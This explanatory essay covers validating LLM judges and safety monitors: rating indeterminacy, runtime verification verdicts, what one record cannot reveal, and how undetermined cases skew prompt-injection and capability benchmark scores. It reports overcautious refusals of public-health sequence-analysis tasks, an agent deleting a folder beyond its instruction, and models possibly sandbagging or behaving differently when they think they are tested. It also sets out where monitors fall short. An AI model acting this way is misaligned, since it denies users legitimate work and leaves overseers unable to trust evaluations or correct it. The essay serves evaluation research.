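Asking people is a more direct way to find disputed cases, but raters normally have to pick one answer even if they think two are defensible, so they can't report a dispute. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this forced choice with a response set, in which each rater selects every answer they consider reasonable. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that an item has more than one reasonable answer. Even a single rater may recognize this, for example when a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another.

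Suppose 100 people answer the question "Is this comment toxic?" about two comments. The figures for comment A follow an example by Guerdan and colleagues. In that example, raters who find both answers reasonable are equally likely to choose either when they must pick one.

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Yes" under forced choice | "Yes" in the response set |
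|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Comment B | 35 | 65 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

Forced choice splits the raters 35 to 65 on both comments. But a moderator who removes any comment that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic would remove A and keep B. Asking more people would not help, since the split would stay the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified. In a yes/no task, that means adding a third option, "maybe", and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

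The missing information can also lead a developer to choose the wrong LLM judge. Suppose that, over repeated samples, one judge gives the same response sets for comment A as people do, but always chooses "no" when it rates both answers reasonable and must pick one. It chooses "yes" 20% of the time, against 35% for people, so it appears to disagree with them. A second judge never rates both answers reasonable and chooses "yes" 35% of the time. It matches people's forced choices perfectly, but the moderator's rule would keep the comment based on this judge's response sets and remove it based on people's.

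### How the usual validation picks a worse judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of comments and the factual consistency of summaries. For each measure of agreement between judges and people, they identified the judge it would select, then checked how well that judge decided which outputs to suppress or estimated how common a property was. In the published version, which covers nine commercial models, they found that judges selected by validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

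A slightly earlier version, with eight models, gives details for Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. Forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. But Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions to allow or suppress a comment were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were. Newer models have replaced both, so the ranking no longer matters much. The form of the question caused the misranking, though, and newer judges can also break ties differently from people.

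However, Guerdan and colleagues used existing datasets that contained only people's forced choices, not their response sets, so they had to assume how often someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For comment A, this share is 15 out of 65, or 23%. The researchers tried a range of values for this share, based on how the LLM judges behaved. "People's decisions" in the toxicity result are therefore partly modelled, and the ranking depends on the assumed share.

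How serious the problem is depends on this assumption. Measures that compare only the most popular answers selected poor judges even when the share was small. A measure that compares the full spread of human answers with the judge's did nearly as well as response sets until the share reached about 20% to 30%. Comparing the full spread is therefore an easy improvement for a developer who has only forced choices.

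The researchers could put both kinds of question to the models, so they measured the differences between judges. For the fluency of summaries, the estimated share ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. These differences cause errors even if people never find both answers reasonable. In one such comparison, a measure based on forced choices favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

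Response sets take raters more effort, but a developer may not need many. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct the forced choices on the rest and select judges almost as good as those chosen with full response sets. The correction also matters for calibrated abstention, which only guarantees agreement with the labels used for calibration. If those labels are forced choices, the developer can only guarantee that the judge matches the answers people gave when they had to pick one, even if they thought more than one was reasonable.

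Two judges can also disagree only because one is harsher. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for safety, inserted failures into 2,904 records of coding sessions and had models score the records against written severity rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher scores, and Claude Sonnet and Opus milder ones. With a shared alert threshold, the harsher judge would raise more alarms about the same sessions. If one judge consistently scores two points higher than another, the developer can remove that disagreement by setting a separate threshold for each. Only disagreements that remain after this adjustment could be disputes about the standard.

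### Does the label let a developer avoid stating a policy?

A critic might object that a developer can label cases "controversial" to avoid saying which are acceptable. Policies matter most in these borderline cases, because almost every policy forbids instructions for building a bomb and allows cake recipes. The objection is especially strong for Qwen3Guard, because conflicts between two models produced the label. A company that counts controversial prompts as unsafe has no written criterion for exactly what it has forbidden.

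The reply is that the developer of a general-purpose classifier is often the wrong party to decide. The company that deploys it knows its users and the context, and can set its own rule. Guerdan and colleagues likewise argue that, for judges, the person who uses the ratings should decide how to treat disputed cases, rather than leave this to the habits of raters who had to pick one answer. A content moderator, for example, may want to remove every comment that is toxic on any reasonable reading.

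This reply is convincing only if the company makes the choice. Otherwise an engineer will probably make it without anyone noticing, by writing code that blocks "unsafe" and lets everything else through. Qwen also had to choose when it used the classifier to train a chat model. One version of the training reward gave the model a point only if both its reasoning and its answer were safe, so a controversial answer earned no more than an unsafe one.

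A single setting for controversial content may also be too crude. On Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 88.1 when controversial counts as unsafe and 71.3 when it counts as safe. On a Chinese translation of ToxicChat, it scores higher when controversial counts as safe, at 78.8 compared with 66.7. A company that wanted to match both sets of labels would need a different rule for each kind of content. Qwen3Guard reports a category of harm, such as violence or self-harm, along with its verdict, so a company can write separate rules for different categories, but not for two kinds of violent content that the classifier labels identically.

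Letting the deploying company decide is also a weak answer when the harm would fall on outsiders. A company that runs a fiction-writing app is hurt if its filter annoys novelists, but not if someone uses the app to plan an attack, so it has a reason to choose the permissive setting whether or not that setting is right. For such categories, the critic is right that the classifier's developer, or a regulator, should state what is allowed.

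In either case, the operator can store the label and the rule separately. For the agent that deleted the folder, the operator could record "disputed: does 'clean up' permit deletion?" and block similar commands for now. If the operator later decides that agents must always ask first, the old case becomes a fail under the new rule. The record would still show that the rule did not exist when the agent acted, which matters to anyone using the case to judge the agent.

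## Questions that one record of behaviour cannot answer

Even if everyone agrees on a rule and the log is accurate, the log may not show whether an agent complied. The agent may still be running, so later events could change the answer. Or the rule may concern how two runs differ, but the monitor has a record of only one.

### Three verdicts on a running agent

Runtime verification is the field that checks running programs against formal rules. Researchers usually write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, point out that this logic describes behaviour that never ends, while a monitor only ever has the beginning. Their monitor therefore considers every way the log could continue. It returns:

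- true (a pass) if every continuation satisfies the rule
- false (a fail) if every continuation breaks the rule
- inconclusive (undetermined) if some continuations satisfy it and others break it.

To build the monitor, software translates the rule into two small machines. One tracks whether the agent can still satisfy the rule, and the other tracks whether the agent can still break it. Once only one outcome is possible, the monitor has a verdict that no later event can change.

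Suppose an office agent has three rules. The approval rule is "never send data before approval", where each sending needs its own approval. The report rule is "eventually file a report". The answer rule is "every request is eventually answered". The monitor's verdicts after each step are:

| Step | Event | Approval rule | Report rule | Answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A colleague requests the sales figures | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
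| 2 | A manager approves one sending | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| 3 | The agent sends the figures | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| 4 | The agent files its report | undetermined | pass | undetermined |
| 5 | A colleague requests the customer list | undetermined | pass | undetermined |
| 6 | The agent sends the list without approval | fail | pass | undetermined |

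The monitor can refute the approval rule but cannot confirm it while the agent runs, because the agent could send something without approval at any moment. An agent that has obeyed the rule for a year still has not passed. If the rule were worded so that one approval covered everything afterwards, it would pass at step 2. Bauer and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which a program must not start a thread before it has initialised. Once the program has initialised without starting a thread first, the rule stays true whatever the program does next.

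Conversely, the monitor can confirm the report rule as soon as the agent files the report, but can never refute it, because an agent that hasn't filed one still might. The monitor can neither confirm nor refute the answer rule, because whatever the log contains, the agent might go on to answer every request or might ignore one forever. The rule sets no deadline, so even a request that has waited for a month doesn't break it.

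All three rules get a verdict once the run is over, because the run can no longer continue. If the agent had stopped after step 5, it would have passed the approval and report rules but failed the answer rule, because the customer list was still outstanding. Checks on finished runs therefore avoid this problem. For example, *AgentLTL* (2026) checks whether an agent searched before giving its final answer, whether it opened a file, and whether everything it cited appears in some tool's output. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies formal rules to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, including about 36,700 runs from one benchmark.

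For an agent that runs indefinitely, the developer can add a deadline to a rule, such as "Answer every request within ten steps." The agent breaks this rule if a request is still unanswered at the eleventh step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes such rules as among the easiest to deploy. It adds that limiting the false-alarm rate over a rolling period requires a richer language than basic temporal logic, which cannot do arithmetic.

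### Events missing from the log

These verdicts also depend on the log containing every relevant event. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) explains that standard monitors treat an event missing from the log as one that did not happen. If the logging software lost the manager's approval at step 2, such a monitor would wrongly fail the agent at step 3. Ferrando and Malvone instead use separate entries for "true" and "false", so a missing entry can mean "unknown".

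Knowledge of the system can sometimes replace a missing observation. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system whose errors the monitor cannot observe. If the system enters recovery mode only after an error, the monitor can infer the error from the change of mode. This works only if runs with an error eventually look different from runs without one.

### When waiting cannot help

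A rule is monitorable if, after every possible log, some finite continuation would give a pass or a fail. The approval and report rules are monitorable, but the answer rule is not. Monitorability means that a verdict always remains possible, but it doesn't guarantee one. For example, an agent that always follows the approval rule never gets a verdict on it while running.

Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a standard collection of specification patterns, drawn from a survey of rules that engineers use. Of the 97 usable formulas in linear temporal logic, 43 gave a monitor that returns "inconclusive" on every log, and the other 54 were monitorable. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) gives "every request is eventually answered" as an example of a rule that always remains undetermined.

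Some rules start out decidable but can become impossible to settle. Take the rule "either the agent's first action is a backup, or it makes infinitely many backups". If the agent starts with a backup, it passes at once. If it starts with anything else, only the second half of the rule matters, and no finite log can settle that. Bauer and colleagues use the term "ugly prefix" for a log after which no further actions can lead to a verdict, and the monitor can stop when it reaches one.

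"Undetermined" can therefore mean either that the monitor should wait or that waiting is pointless. A record should show which applies, because in the second case the developer has to change the rule. An earlier design that Bauer and colleagues discuss uses the same state for all logs after which a violation can no longer be detected. That state includes both logs that have satisfied the rule and logs that can never show whether it is satisfied, so anyone who reads it as a pass also counts undetermined cases as passes.

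### "Presumably true" and "presumably false"

For the answer rule, a monitor with three verdicts returns "inconclusive" whether the agent has answered every request or ignored fifty. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, therefore split "inconclusive" in two. If the log does not settle the matter, their monitor reports what the verdict would be if the run ended now. For the answer rule, that is "presumably true" if every request so far has been answered and "presumably false" if any has not.

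In the office example, the answer rule is presumably false at steps 1 and 2, while the sales figures are outstanding, and presumably true at steps 3 and 4. It is presumably false again at step 5 and presumably true at step 6. The operator now knows when a request is waiting and could set an alert for any that waits too long. The operator can still convert both labels back to "undetermined" for a report.

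However, "presumably" does not mean "probably". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) discusses a traffic-light rule whose presumptive verdict depends only on the light's last observed state. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider describe behaviour that gets the verdict "presumably true" at every step but never satisfies the rule. An agent that must eventually settle on one of two backup sites but alternates between them forever would be an example. Whenever the operator looks, the agent is using one site, so it would have complied if the run had ended there.

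*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) grades how badly a system breaks a rule. Suppose a drone must always be stable but wobbles during take-off. An ordinary monitor returns a permanent fail. The paper's monitor reports a partial violation and updates its verdict when the drone becomes stable. With these grades, every formula in the collection that Bauer and colleagues used is monitorable. But the original yes-or-no questions remain open. For example, the graded monitor still can't distinguish a drone that will eventually stay stable from one that will keep wobbling and recovering.

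Fischer's monitor instead predicts whether the rule will hold and gives a confidence score. It assumes that the system moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities, and that every possible move has at least some known minimum probability. It uses the moves observed so far to construct the most likely such system, in which the rule holds with probability 0 or 1. The score compares how well this system fits the log with how well the best-fitting system that gives the opposite prediction does.

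For example, suppose a program has returned to the same waiting state 1,000 times and each possible move from that state has a probability of at least 1%. If another move were possible, the chance of never having seen it would be at most 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Fischer proves that the prediction is eventually correct and that confidence then grows without limit. These assumptions fit a simple controller better than an AI agent, whose next action can depend on everything in its context. If an agent changed its behaviour on a certain date, the log from before that date would show no sign of it.

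### Properties that need two runs

One log cannot answer a question such as "Does this model behave differently when it believes it is being tested?" It shows what the model did in one situation, but the answer also depends on what the model would have done in the other. Ending the run or adding a deadline therefore does not help.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studies this kind of question using data leaks. Several customers share an AI service, and one asks for the delivery address on their account. The assistant replies with an address, but the transcript does not show whether it is the customer's own or someone else's. The operator can check by changing another customer's data and repeating the request. If the address in the reply changes too, the reply depended on data it should not have used. Researchers call the rule that replies must not depend on other customers' data a 2-safety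 hyperproperty, because a violation shows only in a pair of runs.

A single record can still provide evidence. If the assistant gives the delivery address as "O+", which is a blood type, something has probably gone wrong. Xu therefore asks how accurate a monitor could be with one record. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean records it approves. Blocking everything, approving everything and tossing a coin all score 50%.

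Let A be the set of records that a monitor approves. A clean run produces a record in A with probability P₀(A), and a leaking run does so with probability P₁(A). The balanced accuracy is

½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is the largest value this difference can take. Hence

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

A monitor reaches this limit if it approves exactly the records that are more likely to come from a clean run. Without further evidence, no monitor can exceed the limit, however intelligent it is or however much computation it uses.

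Suppose 40% of leaks show a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address, and the other 60% look exactly like clean records. The distance is 0.4, so the limit is 70%. The best monitor blocks the records with the wrong kind of value and approves the rest. It catches 40% of leaks and approves all clean records, for an average of 70%. If it also blocked half of the remaining records at random, it would catch 70% of leaks but approve only 50% of clean records, and its average would fall to 60%.

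In this example, limits in the evidence account for 30 points of the shortfall from 100%. If a monitor scored 60%, the other 10 points would be due to the monitor, and a better monitor could recover only those.

### A shortfall in the monitor

To test monitors against this limit, Xu built records for which the distance is known exactly. The records used 40 kinds of personal field, each with four interchangeable values. In the hardest cases, a random draw decided which value belonged to the customer and which to another customer, so leaked and clean records had the same distribution. In easier cases, a chosen share of the leaks showed a value from a different field.

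When every leak showed a value of the wrong kind, the distance was 1 and a perfect score was possible. A 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the value belonged to the requested field. The nine language models that acted as monitors averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%. The records contained all the necessary evidence, so the average shortfall of 39.1 points was entirely due to the monitors' errors.

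When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind, the average across the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. The remaining 16.2 points are unexplained and may reflect the models' ability or another missing instruction. The same instruction made no real difference when leaked and clean records had the same distribution, as the bound requires.

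Evidence can also be present in a record but unusable. In one control, the leaked value was always of the right kind, but anyone who knew how Xu had generated the records could still use the value to tell leaked from clean records perfectly. The theoretical limit was again 100%, but the models scored 49.8% and the short program 50.0%, because nothing about the value looked wrong. A monitor in this position needs a fact from outside the record.

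The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Current monitors may therefore do better when the evidence is in the record, but the limit applies to them too.

### A shortfall in the evidence

When leaked and clean records have the same distribution, the distance is 0 and the limit is 50%. Xu used these cases to test what a second run adds. The comparison rule told the monitor to block the reply if the stated value differed between the two runs. With only one record, the monitor had to imagine the second run. The figures are average balanced accuracy:

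| Evidence | Without the comparison rule | With the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| An actual second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

A monitor with only one record falls short entirely because it lacks evidence. Asking it to imagine a second run adds no evidence, and the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Usually the monitor just repeated the value from the record it had. An actual second run provided the evidence, but monitors used it poorly until they had an explicit rule for comparing the runs.

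The correct verdict on these single records is always "undetermined". Xu gave the monitors a "cannot verify" option, but they returned it in only 12.6% of cases, and no model returned it more than 24% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean records. Adding a third verdict to a monitor's instructions therefore does not guarantee that the monitor will use it, even when the record contains no evidence either way.

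### Making a second run useful

Chatbots rarely word a reply the same way twice, so a rule that blocks any difference between runs would block nearly everything. Comparing only the requested value avoids this. The monitor then misses a leak only if every run happens to show the same value. With four possible values and two runs, the chance of this is one in four, so the monitor would catch 75% of leaks and have a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. The monitors scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four.

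A monitor that compares only the requested value can miss leaks elsewhere in the reply. When the leaked detail was an attribute mentioned in passing, such monitors caught 1.4% of the leaks. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% but also blocked 75.7% of clean replies. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which differences matter.

Two runs are also too few if the rule concerns how often a model does something. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of tasks when it believes someone is watching and on 15% when it does not. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the distance between the two distributions of behaviour, so halving the distance quadruples the number. Here ε is 0.05, and the tester would need hundreds of runs of each kind.

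The second property Xu tested was sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. One record of a model agreeing with a user doesn't show whether it would have agreed with the opposite opinion, and monitors given one record scored 49.6% on average. Adding a second run with the opinion reversed, together with the comparison rule, raised the average to 83.9%. Individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o scored 10 points lower with the rule than without it, so a developer has to validate each monitor separately for each property. Xu did not test whether models behave differently under observation.

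Test awareness is harder to study because the tester has to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping everything else the same. If the model takes both runs for tests, it may behave well in both. The comparison would then find no difference, even though the model might act differently in real use, which is also a problem for release decisions. Xu similarly argues that a system can behave well on reruns if it recognises them, so matching results show how it behaved in those runs, not how it behaves in general.

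A claim that one record cannot settle a question also needs checking. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two LLM judges wrongly certified all 40 fields as impossible to decide from one record. In 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, the other customer's value was larger or later, so a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings, including that models given the customer's true value reached 90% without a comparison rule. Those models had partly relied on the size of the values, and the corrected figure is the 68.2% in the table.

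## What happens when undetermined cases count as passes

Safety results are usually published as percentages, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Whoever computes the percentage has to decide how to count undetermined cases. If they count as passes, an AI agent looks safer the more often the test breaks down.

### Broken runs with a perfect score

Agent Security Bench tests whether agents resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) examines a version with 400 cases. In each case, the agent has a role, such as financial analyst, and can use two harmless tools and one attacker's tool, whose description contains the injected instruction. If the agent calls the attacker's tool, a specific text appears in the transcript. The scoring software searches for that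 text and records a successful attack if it finds it. Otherwise, it records a failed attack, which counts as a pass for the agent. Because there is no third verdict, an empty transcript also counts as a pass.

Bounite and Iklassov produced empty transcripts by mistake while testing delimiters, a defence that puts markers around the user's task to separate it from other text. The benchmark's software opens each conversation with two system messages, a format that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B do not accept. In four runs, two for each model, the server rejected all 400 requests before they reached a model, and the software reported an attack success rate of 0% each time. It also reported 0% for four partial runs with a third model, in which every request ended in a server error.

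Anyone who trusted these scores would have concluded that delimiters stop every attack. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in about 8% of cases on Gemma-3-27B and 20% on Qwen3.5-9B. When Bounite and Iklassov corrected the message format and repeated the test, delimiters made no clear difference to the success rate on Gemma-3-27B and lowered it by about 8 percentage points on Qwen3.5-9B.

Even those 8 points reflected little gain in security. With delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B called a tool in 44% of cases, down from 81%, and when it did, attacks succeeded about as often as before. Its completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell from 33.5% to 14.8%. The cases without a tool call are still passes, because the agent received the request and did nothing harmful. Bounite and Iklassov therefore keep inaction separate from the undetermined state, which they reserve for errors, rejected requests, crashes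 and output cut off before any action. They report the share of cases with at least one tool call next to the attack success rate, so readers can tell whether an agent is safer or just inactive.

### A defence that looked neutral

A rate of exactly 0% might make someone check the logs, but a partly broken run can give a plausible rate. With the delimiter defence, the software rejected 71 of the 400 cases for Mistral-Nemo-12B in one run and 64 in another, compared with 4 without it. The reported attack success rate was 30.0% with delimiters and 30.5% without, so the defence seemed to have no effect. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time without the defence and 35.6% with it.

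This increase suggests that delimiters made the agent more vulnerable, but it is not conclusive. Verdicts on this benchmark also depend on the order in which the agent sees its tools, which a random seed decides. The defence raised the rate by 5.3 points with one seed and 5.6 with the other, but Bounite and Iklassov calculate that seed effects could account for 9.7 points in the worst case. Even so, the evidence does not support the conclusion that the defence was harmless, which the original scores implied.

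### Reporting a range

Suppose a test has N cases, of which f are failures and u are undetermined. If none of the undetermined cases is really a failure, the failure rate is f/N. If all of them are, it is (f + u)/N. Hence

f/N ≤ failure rate ≤ (f + u)/N.

Here a failure is a successful attack. In the run with 71 rejected cases, 120 attacks succeeded, so the rate for all 400 cases lies between 120/400, or 30.0%, and 191/400, or 47.8%. By counting the rejected cases as passes, the software had reported the most favourable value in that range. The same calculation for other runs gives:

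| Run (400 cases each) | Successful attacks | Undetermined | Rate if undetermined cases count as passes | Rate if they are left out | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, no defence | 122 | 4 | 30.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% to 31.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, delimiters | 120 | 71 | 30.0% | 36.5% | 30.0% to 47.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 72 | 16 | 18.0% | 18.8% | 18.0% to 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, all requests rejected | 0 | 400 | 0% | none | 0% to 100% |

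Ranges can also be compared. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the result is most favourable to the delimiters if no rejected case with the defence was a successful attack and all four without it were. The attack success rate is then 30.0% with the delimiters and 31.5% without them, a reduction of 1.5 points. Under the opposite assumptions, the rates are 47.8% and 30.5%, an increase of about 17 points. So whatever would have happened in the rejected cases, the delimiters reduced successful attacks in this pair of runs by at most 1.5 points.

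The range covers only the uncertainty from missing verdicts, not sampling error, so it is not a confidence interval. Testing more cases will not narrow it if the same share of them breaks, but rerunning the broken cases can. If a tester fixed the message format, reran 50 of the 71 rejected cases and saw 18 successful attacks, the range would shrink to between 34.5% and 39.8%.

### When leaving cases out is fair

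Many researchers leave undetermined cases out and compute the rate from the rest. This is fair if the chance that a case is undetermined doesn't depend on its correct verdict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful and a power cut destroys 200 of them at random. Around 80 of the remaining 800 will be harmful, so the estimate is still about 10%.

Now suppose nothing is lost, but the LLM judge that reads the transcripts refuses to process half of the harmful ones and a tenth of the harmless ones. It judges the rest correctly, failing 50 transcripts and passing 810. Leaving out the refusals gives a failure rate of 5.8%, and counting them as passes gives 5%, but the true rate is 10%. Counting them as failures gives 19%, so the range from 5% to 19% contains the true rate.

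Some LLM judges refuse far more often than others on the same prompts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 LLM judges give the same verdict when a question is reworded. In one task, the judges chose which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 249 of 1,000 calls, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet also gave 168 answers that the software could not parse. A developer who counted both problems as formatting errors would see a 41.7% error rate and might rewrite the output instructions, which would not fix the refusals.

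Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that these verdicts are "not missing at random", since a judge is most likely to refuse sensitive topics. Rewording a question can also change whether the judge answers at all. In one of two checks, they compared the three Claude judges only on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered in both wordings. The results hardly changed, so the differences between the judges were not due to their answering different items.

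That check doesn't cover the items Sonnet refused, so they also calculated a range. Refusals left 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs of answers incomplete. Depending on the missing verdicts, Sonnet would agree with itself across the two wordings in anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6% of pairs, an uncertainty that a single figure from the completed pairs would not show.

Leaving cases out is easier to defend when the fault lies in the test equipment. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. To analyze why agents fail, they kept only trials that ended in a correct solution, a wrong solution or a timeout. They removed about 27% of the original trials because these ended in infrastructure failures such as sandbox crashes, login errors and interruptions at the model's provider.

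A provider interruption probably has little to do with how well an agent was solving its task, but a sandbox crash might, since an agent can cause one by using too much memory. Buchanan and colleagues found that some tasks had memory or disk limits so tight that even a correct solution could reach them. The share of missing trials is also large. If 27% of an agent's trials are missing and it solves 60% of the others, its success rate over all trials could be anywhere from 44% to 71%. Leaving these trials out is reasonable for studying how agents fail, but a developer who needs a precise success rate should rerun them.

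### Inconclusive firearms comparisons

Forensic scientists have argued over the same problem. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two cartridge cases and concludes that the same gun fired them, that different guns did, or that the comparison is inconclusive. In *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions*, Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020) re-examined studies of examiners' error rates and found that the rates depend heavily on how inconclusive results are counted.

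A study published by the Ames Laboratory in 2014 included 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. Examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 of them, wrongly declared a match in 22 and called 735 inconclusive. The error rate is 1.0% if inconclusive results count as correct, 1.5% if they are left out and 34.8% if they count as errors.

Examiners gave inconclusive results in 34% of comparisons between different guns but in only about 1% of comparisons where the same gun had fired both cartridges. In that study, an inconclusive result was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different, even though a jury might take it as neutral. An AI developer can check for the same pattern by running a monitor on cases with known answers and comparing how often it abstains on harmful and harmless ones. If the two rates differ, leaving out the undetermined cases will distort the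 results.

### Refusals in tests of dangerous capabilities

Some tests measure whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. The developer is reassured if the model cannot do the tasks. If the model refuses a task and the software records the task as unsolved, the refusal counts as evidence of inability, and therefore as a pass on the safety check.

Counting refusals as inability can be badly misleading, because a model that refuses a task in one setting may still be able to do it. Someone who gets around the refusal with a jailbreak, or removes it by retraining an open-weight model, can use whatever ability the model has. Suppose a model could complete 50 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses 30, including 20 that it could have completed. It then solves 30, so its score is 30% if refusals count as inability and 43% if they are left out. Both scores are below the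 model's actual ability of 50%, which falls within the range of 30% to 60% found by counting all the refusals first as failures and then as successes.

Refusals lower the score on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. An agent solves a challenge by submitting a secret string, so an agent that refuses gets the same result as one that tries and fails.

*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) leaves refusals out instead. In its 100 tasks, agents analyse genetic sequences from pathogens, for example to identify a variant or detect signs of genetic engineering. This is public health work, but models often refuse it. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. They ran each combination three times per task. The share of refusals ranged from none to almost a third. OpenAI's models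 refused 27% to 29% of tasks in one harness and 8% to 9% of the same tasks in another. The models' knowledge of biology was the same in both, so counting refusals as inability would make their scores vary with the harness for reasons unrelated to ability.

But leaving refusals out means that models are scored on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called PI and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tied for first place, each with an average pass rate of 50.2%. Opus's score covers only 83 tasks, because it refused every attempt at the other 17. If refusals counted as failures, Opus would score at most 42% and GPT-5.5 about 46%, assuming that GPT-5.5's refusals were spread evenly. Neither way of counting shows which model would do better if both attempted every task.

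Bhasin and colleagues also point out that a model could raise its score by refusing the tasks it is most likely to get wrong, though they saw no sign of this in the models they tested. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model trying to look harmless would instead refuse the tasks it could solve. Excluding refusals from the score doesn't prevent this. It is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and to report the number of refusals if any remain.

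Timeouts need similar care, because a timeout is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability altogether. Buchanan and colleagues grade whatever an agent has produced when its time runs out, and 11.8% of these attempts pass. Bhasin and colleagues count a timeout without an answer as wrong, because experts finish well within the six hours allowed. Both are sensible ways to measure what an agent can do within a limit, but an attacker may be willing to wait longer. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in one harness than in another, and most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long.

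### Requiring evidence for a pass

A benchmark can avoid most of these problems by making a pass depend on evidence. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, tested agents on office tasks in which someone had planted a malicious instruction, for example in a web page or a file. Before each run, the researchers specified which events would show unsafe behaviour, such as protected data appearing in a report. The verdict then follows this rule:

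- If any of these events appears in the records, the run is unsafe.
- If none appears and the records are complete enough to judge, the run is safe.
- If none appears but the records are too incomplete to judge, the run is undetermined.

The rule treats the two verdicts differently because it takes less evidence to prove a leak than to rule one out. One email containing a password proves that the agent leaked it, even if half of the log is missing. Showing that the agent leaked nothing requires records of every place the password could have gone. Failing the task does not by itself make a case undetermined, since complete records can still show that the agent did nothing unsafe.

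Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 were unsafe, 1,971 were safe and 128 (2.0%) were undetermined. In 97 of the undetermined runs, the software failed to export the agent's files. In the other 31, the agent's turn failed, its tools were unavailable or the session record was missing.

Yet the headline figure still treats these runs favourably. Zhou and colleagues define the attack success rate as unsafe runs divided by all runs, so the undetermined ones count in the same way as safe ones. Overall this makes little difference, since the rate is 68.0% and the range extends only to 70.0%. It can matter more for a single agent. The four harnesses that ran the model Qwen3.7-Plus had these results over 328 runs each:

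| Harness | Unsafe | Undetermined | Reported rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 152 | 9 | 46.3% | 46.3% to 49.1% |
| Claude Code | 152 | 22 | 46.3% | 46.3% to 53.0% |
| Hermes | 168 | 1 | 51.2% | 51.2% to 51.5% |
| Codex | 168 | 7 | 51.2% | 51.2% to 53.4% |

By the reported rate, Claude Code ties for first place and is 5 points safer than Hermes. But 22 of its runs were undetermined, so it could be slightly less safe than Hermes. OpenClaw was safer than Hermes in these runs, whatever happened in the undetermined ones.

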